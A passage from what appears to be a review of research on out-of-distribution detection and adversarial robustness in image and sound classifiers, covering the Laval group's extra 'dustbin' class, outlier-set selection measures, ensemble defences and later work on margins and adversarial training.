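| SVHN | CIFAR-100 (most protective) | 95.38 | 0.34 | 4.28 | 99.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 88.04 | – | 11.95 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (least protective) | 87.75 | 0.03 | 12.22 | 21.41 |
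| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (most protective) | 85.37 | 5.65 | 8.97 | 85.10 |
| UrbanSound | none | 67.27 | – | 32.73 | – |
| UrbanSound | spoken commands (least protective) | 65.05 | 2.02 | 32.93 | 26.07 |
| UrbanSound | environmental sounds (most protective) | 63.13 | 12.02 | 24.85 | 55.40 |

With the most protective set, the network rejected far more OOD inputs in every task. It also rejected more normal inputs, up to 12.02% of the city noises, but gave fewer wrong answers on normal inputs.

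The averages for the most protective sets include the outlier set that the network trained on. Without it, the CIFAR-10 average falls only from 85.1% to 84.8%, but the UrbanSound average falls from 55.4% to 39.7%. The UrbanSound network rejected 86.85% of the environmental sounds, the kind it had trained on, but only 35.26% of the spoken commands and 44.10% of the acoustic scenes.

Abbasi and colleagues report that their networks outperform threshold detectors on all three tasks, but the same problem affects this comparison. The strongest threshold detector on images was the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an input lies from the known classes in feature space. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, it rejected 80.7% of OOD images on average, against 85.1% for the dustbin class. If the average leaves out CIFAR-100, which only the dustbin network had trained on, the Mahalanobis detector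 rejected more, 90.2% against 84.8%. However, it also had an advantage, since Abbasi and colleagues tuned it separately for each OOD set on 1,000 examples from that set, so the comparison doesn't settle which method is better.

The 2020 slides also report a test of whether the ranking holds for networks trained to give outliers low confidence instead of rejecting them. The results were mixed with CIFAR-10 as the known classes. The last column gives the percentage of OOD images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images.

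| Outlier set | Entropy | Coverage (%) | Distance | AUROC (%) | OOD images accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 1.54 | 9.04 | 2.39 | 86.38 | 75.04 |
| iSUN | 1.77 | 13.28 | 2.68 | 86.20 | 77.03 |
| LSUN | 2.04 | 12.93 | 2.95 | 93.31 | 38.59 |
| TinyImageNet | 1.91 | 16.46 | 2.68 | 93.89 | 34.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.16 | 21.39 | 2.49 | 93.03 | 26.13 |

Abbasi and colleagues write that the most protective set gives both a higher average AUROC and fewer false positives. Here the most protective set, CIFAR-100, gave fewer false positives, but TinyImageNet and LSUN both gave a higher AUROC. iSUN also did slightly worse than SVHN, although it scored higher on entropy and coverage. These AUROC differences are under one point and may be due to chance. The large differences do fit the measures, since the two sets with the lowest entropy did much worse than the other three. With SVHN as the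 known classes, the measures also correctly identified the best and worst natural sets.

### How far to trust the measures

Using the measures led to a good outlier set in all three tasks. But each task had only three to five natural candidates, and Abbasi and colleagues already knew from the 2018 experiment that CIFAR-100 worked much better than SVHN as an outlier set for CIFAR-10. The results therefore support the conjecture, but the test was not very demanding.

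Coverage distance looks like the weakest of the three. In both image tasks, Gaussian noise had the smallest distance but produced the worst network. In the sound task, the acoustic scenes had the smallest distance, and the low-confidence network trained on them had an AUROC of 45.4%, worse than guessing. Abbasi and colleagues are right to use distance only to choose between otherwise similar sets.

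The noise result also shows how much the measures depend on the plain network's features. Noise looks nothing like a photograph, yet the plain network places it nearer to the known classes than it places any natural set. A plain network only needs features that separate its classes, so it may discard the information that would identify an outlier. Training a dustbin class then changes those features. Another architecture might rank the same candidates differently, and the 2019 paper uses only one per task.

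A more basic problem is that known data would get the best scores. Abbasi and colleagues computed the measures for CIFAR-10's own test images and got an entropy of 2.30, coverage of 81% and a distance of 1.03, better than any natural outlier set on all three. Choosing outliers by these measures alone would fill the dustbin class with images that the network should accept. Abbasi and colleagues avoided this by first removing CIFAR-100 classes that overlap with CIFAR-10, but that requires labels. For unlabelled collections, *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes two methods, UDG and ETOOD, that use clustering to find the known-class images in them.

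### Is it diversity that counts?

A simpler possible explanation for CIFAR-100's success is that its variety helped the network more than the position of its outliers around the known classes did. Even after Abbasi and colleagues removed the overlapping classes, it contained 75 kinds of object, while SVHN contains only ten digits.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich gave evidence for this in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018). They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as outliers and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector finds OOD inputs with few false alarms. The area was 78.5% with ten outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and further classes barely helped. When they instead used CIFAR-10 as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier, detection was hardly better than with the plain network.

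They also found that closeness matters, as the idea of protection implies. In their text experiments, making the outliers more like the known data improved detection significantly, because otherwise the network could learn to recognize the outliers by superficial cues. But closeness is not enough, since giving more weight to the hardest outliers made the network slightly worse at detecting noise.

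*Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (Yao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical argument for training on diverse outliers. Many possible detectors fit the training outliers perfectly but classify other inputs differently. Each new kind of outlier can rule some of these detectors out, so the worst one remaining either improves or stays the same. Yao and colleagues use this to derive an upper bound on detection error that cannot rise as the outlier set grows more diverse. However, their proof compares an outlier set with another set that contains it, so it doesn't show whether CIFAR-100 or LSUN is the better choice, since neither contains the other. The Laval measures are meant for that kind of choice.

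Diversity also seems to matter less when there is only one class to protect. In anomaly detection, a model typically learns a single normal class and flags everything else. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) confirms that more outlier classes help, but reports good results with just one. A network trained to tell automobiles from beavers was a competitive detector of non-automobiles, even when the test contained no beavers. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski (2022) got an AUROC of 79.3% on an ImageNet benchmark with a single well-chosen outlier image. These results are hard to reconcile with a strict need for diversity. They fit the idea of protection a little better, since one class should need fewer outliers around it than ten, though a single image can hardly surround a class.

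### Sampling and synthesizing outliers

Later researchers have mostly stopped ranking whole datasets. They start with one large pool and pick or create useful outliers during training.

In *DOS*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) choose outliers that are both varied and close to the in-distribution data to train a network with a K+1 class. At each training step, they cluster a batch of candidate outliers by their features to get variety. To get closeness, they take from each cluster the outlier with the lowest dustbin probability, which is the one the network is most likely to accept by mistake.

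They compared this with random sampling and with a "greedy" method that takes the hardest outliers regardless of variety. The known classes came from CIFAR-100. The table shows the average percentage of OOD images the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal ones.

| Outlier pool | Random | Greedy | DOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 small web images | 39.9 | 50.2 | 24.4 |
| Shrunken ImageNet | 7.6 | 8.0 | 3.2 |

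The greedy method was worse than random sampling with both pools, which supports the Laval view that outliers need to be evenly spread as well as close. The choice of pool made a larger difference than the sampling method. Switching to ImageNet reduced the random-sampling figure by 32 points, while replacing random sampling with DOS on the web images reduced it by 15. Abbasi and colleagues' question of which dataset to start from therefore still matters a great deal, and DOS does not resolve it.

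*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) uses the selection method closest to softmax-based entropy. The paper deals with datasets where some classes are common and others rare. Its method uses the network's predictions to sort outliers into those that resemble common classes, rare classes or neither, then trains the network on a balanced mix of the three groups. Like the histogram test, this keeps the outliers from gathering around a few known classes.

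Another option is to create new outliers from old ones. In *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023) change the pixels of real outliers in small steps, each chosen to make the network treat the image less like an outlier. They then train on a mixture of altered and unaltered outliers. Compared with ordinary outlier exposure, this reduced the share of accepted OOD images from 13.8% to 11.7% for CIFAR-10 and from 61.9% to 60.1% for ImageNet. Altering every outlier could make detection worse. In the same tests, a method that generates outliers from the known data alone accepted 34.3% of OOD images for CIFAR-10, which supports the Laval group's preference for natural outliers.

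Yao and colleagues instead blend pairs of outliers, aiming to add kinds of outlier that the pool lacks. The 2018 Laval blends combined two known images to fill the space between classes. Yao and colleagues report that blending outliers cut the share of OOD images accepted by 24.4% for CIFAR-10 and 43.8% for CIFAR-100, relative to earlier methods.

The Laval measures seem to have had little influence on this work. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues cite the 2019 paper, and Yao and colleagues do not discuss it in their review of earlier methods. All three groups support its premise that the choice of outliers matters, but none tests its measures. Their methods have surpassed those measures for picking individual outliers from a large pool, because they can adjust the selection as the network learns.

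The choice of outliers still matters in recent work. Li and colleagues found in 2025 that outlier exposure helped a CIFAR-10 network detect most kinds of new object but not MNIST digits, probably because digits look so different from the photographs it was trained on. *AOE*, whose method works best with outliers related to the known classes, suggests giving such outliers more weight in future. But even outliers that are varied and close to the known classes can leave much undetected, as in the ImageNet tests of *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

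All of these methods assume there are plenty of outliers to choose from. *AP-OOD* argues that when outliers are scarce, a detector should work with however many are available.

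## Whether adversarial examples are out-of-distribution inputs

Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong, and they can look unchanged to a person. Researchers had mostly treated adversarial examples and OOD inputs as separate problems. In February 2018, Abbasi and Gagné argued that over-generalization may cause both. If so, a dustbin class trained on ordinary outliers should also help against adversarial examples.

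Attackers differ in how much they know about the target network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network and can calculate how each pixel affects its output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access and prepares the altered images on another network, since images that fool one network often fool others. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows how the defence works but does not have the network's trained weights.

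The attacks in the Laval papers also differ in how they change an image. Fast Gradient Sign (FGS) takes one step of fixed size in a direction that raises the network's error, and iterative FGS takes many small steps. DeepFool searches for a very small change that moves the image just across the nearest boundary between two classes. The Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack also keeps the change small but can be set to make the network confident in a wrong class.

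### From empty regions to attacks

The argument is that a plain network over-generalizes, assigning even the empty regions of input space to known classes, and that adversarial examples lie in those regions. Training an extra "dustbin" class on suitable outliers assigns the regions to that class instead, so the augmented network should reject many attacks. An attacker with full access to the network would have to find adversarial examples outside the dustbin regions.

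The starting point has good support. In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual attack by changing images heavily while keeping the network's output the same. They found such inputs spread widely through input space.

It is less clear that adversarial examples lie in empty regions. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) assumes that real data lie on a thin surface within input space, and shows under that assumption that regular adversarial examples lie off the surface but others exist on it. A dustbin class is unlikely to reject those on the surface, because they resemble normal data. Even an example off the surface may be closer to normal images than any natural outlier is.

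### What the dustbin class rejected

In August 2018, Abbasi and colleagues tested the argument with black-box attacks. They generated the attacks on a plain network with different starting weights, using only images that it classified correctly. They then compared augmented networks whose dustbin training sets contained iterative FGS attacks, natural outliers, blended images, or both natural outliers and blended images.

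To make a blend, they took a training image xᵢ, found its nearest neighbour xⱼ from another class in feature space, and averaged the two pixel by pixel:

x′ = 0.5·xᵢ + 0.5·xⱼ

The blends were meant to cover the area around class boundaries, with much less computation than generating many kinds of attack. The table shows each network's error rate on the attacks, in percent.

| Known classes | Attack | Plain network | Dustbin: iterative FGS | Dustbin: natural outliers | Dustbin: blends | Dustbin: natural outliers and blends |
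|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Iterative FGS | 74.10 | 0 | 37.60 | 1.21 | 0.09 |
| MNIST | DeepFool | 98.11 | 58.13 | 83.83 | 12.07 | 4.80 |
| MNIST | C&W | 77.51 | 54.00 | 66.51 | 29.50 | 15.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | Iterative FGS | 48.81 | 0 | 32.79 | 35.72 | 24.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 43.18 | 39.36 | 22.58 | 40.36 | 16.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W | 57.50 | 54.00 | 35.00 | 43.50 | 21.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | Iterative FGS | 77.80 | 0 | 50.45 | 55.00 | 37.45 |
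| CIFAR-100 | DeepFool | 22.80 | 25.28 | 22.32 | 21.13 | 18.41 |

Training the dustbin class on iterative FGS examples stopped that attack completely but did little against DeepFool and C&W on photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the same network rejected only 0.82% of CIFAR-100 images, so learning to reject one family of attacks did not fix over-generalization. The exception was digits, where a network trained this way rejected 80.75% of printed letters.

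The results on DeepFool digits show a gap in the argument. A dustbin class trained on printed letters still left an error rate of 83.83%, and adding blends of two digits cut this to 4.80%. Printed letters probably surround the digit classes, whereas DeepFool stops just past the boundary between two digits, where there are few letters. Blends are more likely to fall there. Regions far from the data and regions near a class boundary can both lack training data, but outliers that cover one need not cover the other.

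The results on photographs fit this explanation less well. On CIFAR-10, training on blends alone barely reduced the network's error rate on DeepFool examples, while training on natural outliers cut it by almost half. The average of two photographs looks like a double exposure, so the network may have learned to recognize double exposures instead of the area between classes. In line with this, the network trained only on blends rejected just 5% of CIFAR-100 images.

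The best evidence for a link between the two problems comes from changing the natural outliers in the dustbin class. With house numbers as the outliers, the CIFAR-10 network rejected none of the one-step FGS attacks and 0.05% of the DeepFool attacks. With CIFAR-100 photographs, it rejected 36.81% and 33.20% respectively, and it also did better on foreign images. When CIFAR-100 supplied the known classes, TinyImageNet outliers worked better than LSUN outliers on both foreign images and attacks.

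The plain CIFAR-100 network still classified 77.20% of DeepFool images correctly, because the attack transferred poorly from the network used to prepare it. The augmented network trained on both kinds of outlier rejected 15.32% of these images, but its error rate was only 4.39 points lower than the plain network's, so most of the rejections replaced correct answers.

### How far an attack has to go

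In their 2019 paper on choosing outlier sets, Abbasi and colleagues varied the strength of black-box FGS attacks on SVHN and CIFAR-10 networks. As the attacks grew stronger, the plain networks made more errors, while the error rate of networks trained on the most protective outlier set fell towards zero. Networks trained on the least protective set did almost as badly as the plain ones.

Abbasi and colleagues also measured the attacks' coverage distance, the average distance to nearby known examples in feature space. The network began to reject attacks reliably only once this distance exceeded that of the protective outlier set. They call these attacks "non-optimal" because the noise is visible. A careful attacker would use the smallest change that works and could stay within that distance. By this measure, slightly altered images need not behave like OOD inputs, although heavily altered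 ones do.

### Attacking the augmented network directly

The February 2018 paper also reports white-box attacks. Abbasi and Gagné ran FGS for two steps and counted an attack as successful if it produced a wrong answer other than the dustbin. On digits, the success rate was 91.91% against the plain network and 37.39% against the augmented one. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 89.18% and 49.28%, respectively.

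Abbasi and Gagné note that more steps can raise the attacks' success rates but also change the image more. Many of the failed attacks may therefore have stopped too soon. The successful attacks on the augmented digit network also did not need larger changes. Their average distortion was 0.173, compared with 0.187 for the plain network.

In August, Abbasi and colleagues instead moved images in the directions given by several attacks and recorded the classes they passed through. The images entered the dustbin class more often than a wrong known class. Images moved towards a neighbour of their own class mostly kept their correct label. The dustbin class therefore lies in the path of standard attacks, but this does not show how well it works against an adaptive attacker, who would plan the attack to avoid it.

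### The ensemble of specialists

A year before the dustbin papers, Abbasi and Gagné's *Robustness to Adversarial Examples Through an Ensemble of Specialists* (2017) treated adversarial examples as unknown inputs that a system should reject. They noticed that when an attack makes a network misclassify images of one class, the network usually assigns them to only a few other classes. If it usually mistakes attacked aeroplanes for birds or ships, for example, one specialist network learns only birds and ships, and another learns the remaining classes, including aeroplanes. Repeating this split for each of K classes gives 2K specialists, and adding a generalist trained on all the classes brings the total to M = 2K + 1 networks.

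With ten classes there are 21 networks, and exactly 11 of them can predict any given class. If all 11 vote for the class, the ensemble averages their probabilities and usually gives a confident answer. If no class gets all 11 votes, the ensemble averages all 21 networks, which lowers the confidence. Black-box attacks should often cause such disagreement, because each specialist is trained on a different set of classes.

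Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble*, derive a limit on confidence when the networks disagree. A class without all its votes has fewer than (M + 1)/2 of them. If every network that votes for the class gives it a probability of at most 1 and every other network gives it roughly 0, the average is below

0.5 + 1/(2M)

With 21 networks, this limit is 0.524. The proof is approximate because it drops the small probabilities that the other networks give the class. For the full ensemble, a more careful count avoids the approximation. Ten of the 21 networks do not cover the class and give it exactly 0. At least one of the other 11 votes for a different class, so it gives this one at most 0.5. The average is therefore at most (10 + 0.5)/21 = 0.5, and a threshold of 0.5 rejects every input on which the networks disagree. The limit does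 not protect against an attack that makes all 11 networks agree on a wrong class.

The table compares the specialists with a plain network and an ordinary ensemble of five. Risk on attacks is the percentage of attacked images that get a wrong answer without being rejected. Risk on normal images also counts correct answers that the system rejects.

| Measure (%) | Plain network | Five ordinary networks | Specialists |
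|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, risk on black-box FGS | 48.21 | 24.02 | 18.58 |
| MNIST, risk on normal images | 0.84 | 1.1 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, risk on black-box FGS | 59.37 | 36.59 | 25.66 |
| CIFAR-10, risk on normal images | 12.11 | 18.5 | 21.25 |
| CIFAR-10, success of white-box iterative FGS | 93.93 | 45.78 | 34.20 |

On digits, the specialists reduced the risk from attacks without increasing the risk on normal images. On CIFAR-10, they reduced the risk from attacks by 34 points but increased the risk on normal images by 9 points, which makes them a poor choice for a system that rarely faces attacks. Ordinary ensembles achieved much of the improvement with five networks instead of 21, so specialization explains only part of it.

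He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that the 2017 ensemble fails against an adaptive attacker. Abbasi and colleagues responded in 2020 with a grey-box test on 100 digits, using C&W attacks prepared on a similar ensemble. The target ensemble rejected 74% of them, and some of the rest were distorted enough that they could mislead a person too. This is encouraging for the grey-box case but does not address the result from He and colleagues, because their attacker had the ensemble's own weights.

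### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that rejecting an attacked image is only slightly easier than classifying it correctly, although part of the appeal of a dustbin class is that rejection seems easier. Suppose a detector classifies a normal image x correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within a distance ε. One can use it to build a classifier that correctly labels every version within ε/2.

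The classifier first runs the detector on the altered image. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches within ε/2 of that image for one that the detector accepts. One must exist, since the original image x is in range. Any image the search finds is within ε of x, so the detector labels it correctly. The search would take far too much computation in practice, but it needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that data, more than computation, seems to limit robust classifiers.

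This can be used to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. For example, a detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a pixel change of 8/255 implies that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists, but the best known classifier reached about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. Later tests completely broke many of these detectors.

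The theorem doesn't contradict the black-box results of 2018, because it concerns the worst possible attack within a given distance. But the theorem makes it very unlikely that a dustbin class trained only on photographs and blends could stop a capable white-box attacker, since that would imply a breakthrough in robust classification too. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), which bypassed ten detection methods, concluded that properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial examples are not. In *GAT*, Yin, Kolouri and Rohde write that detection methods are valid only if the attacker does not know about them.

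By 2025, the standard test of a defence compared accuracy on normal inputs with accuracy under strong attacks, or combinations of them, at a chosen strength. The two-step attacks of February 2018 fall well short of this standard. However, research on detectors still often concentrates on familiar attacks. *AdvScan* (2026), which looks for attacks by analysing power use, focuses on one-step FGS, a standard iterative method and C&W, much the same families as the Laval tests used.

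### Margin consistency

Gagné's later work is about which normal inputs an attacker could easily exploit. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) starts from an image's input margin, the smallest change that would alter the network's answer. Calculating it exactly is infeasible for deep networks, and even estimating it requires attacking each image. The logit margin, the gap between the two highest class scores, takes almost no computation. For example, scores of 5, 3 and 1 give a logit margin of 2.

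A network is margin-consistent if the input margin and the logit margin put all inputs in the same order. Ngnawé and colleagues prove that this holds if and only if, for every attack strength, some cut-off on the logit margin separates vulnerable inputs from safe ones. If the two margins ordered a pair of inputs differently, an attack strength between their input margins would leave only one of them vulnerable, and no cut-off could classify both correctly.

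They tested 32 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, nearly all adversarially trained, meaning trained to label attacked images correctly. For 30 of them, the rank correlation between the two margins was between 0.68 and 0.85, where 1 means identical order. In these networks, the logit margin detected images vulnerable to a pixel change of 8/255 with an AUROC of 93% to 98%. The other two networks had correlations of 0.28 and 0.43 and AUROCs of 67% and 83%. One of them was among the most robust CIFAR-10 networks in the test, so robustness does not guarantee margin consistency. A small extra network trained to estimate the input margin from features raised the two AUROCs to 88% and 94%.

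The dustbin class is for inputs that seem to belong to no known class, whereas a small margin means that a slight change to the input could overturn the network's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. An input far from the training data can have a large margin, since the theorem of Hein and colleagues implies that the gap between scores keeps growing with distance from the data. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that a margin score did consistently worse at OOD detection than a score using more of the class scores.

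Ngnawé and colleagues treat the detection of OOD inputs, attacks and vulnerable inputs as three separate tasks, whereas the 2018 papers tried to handle OOD inputs and attacks together. Logit margins can still help detect some attacks, since the adversarial examples in their experiments had very small margins, as one would expect of images that stop just past a decision boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues left adaptive attacks and OOD inputs to future research.

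*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the logit margin as a common way to score individual images when choosing which to use in adversarial training. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) found that images whose labels flip under perturbation mostly have small margins. It also found that measuring how the scores shifted added almost no information beyond the margin.

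Gagné's group has also studied adversarial training. The 2018 papers had criticized training on attacks for requiring too much computation and depending too heavily on the attacks available. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) call adversarial training and its variants the most successful empirical defences. They studied using adversarial training to adapt an ordinary pre-trained network to a new task. Full-strength attacks from the beginning can stop the network from learning the task, so they start the attack strength at zero and increase it gradually.

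For one network learning to identify aircraft, this raised normal accuracy from 7.7% to 73.8%, and accuracy under attacks of up to 4/255 from 4.8% to 32.0%. On dog breeds, normal accuracy rose from 61.9% to 72.7%, but accuracy under attack fell from 26.9% to 24.3%. To judge such cases, Ngnawé and colleagues introduced "expected robustness", the average accuracy over all attack strengths from zero to the maximum. On dog breeds, it rose from 44.2% to 48.5%, though a developer who expects full-strength attacks would still prefer the original method.
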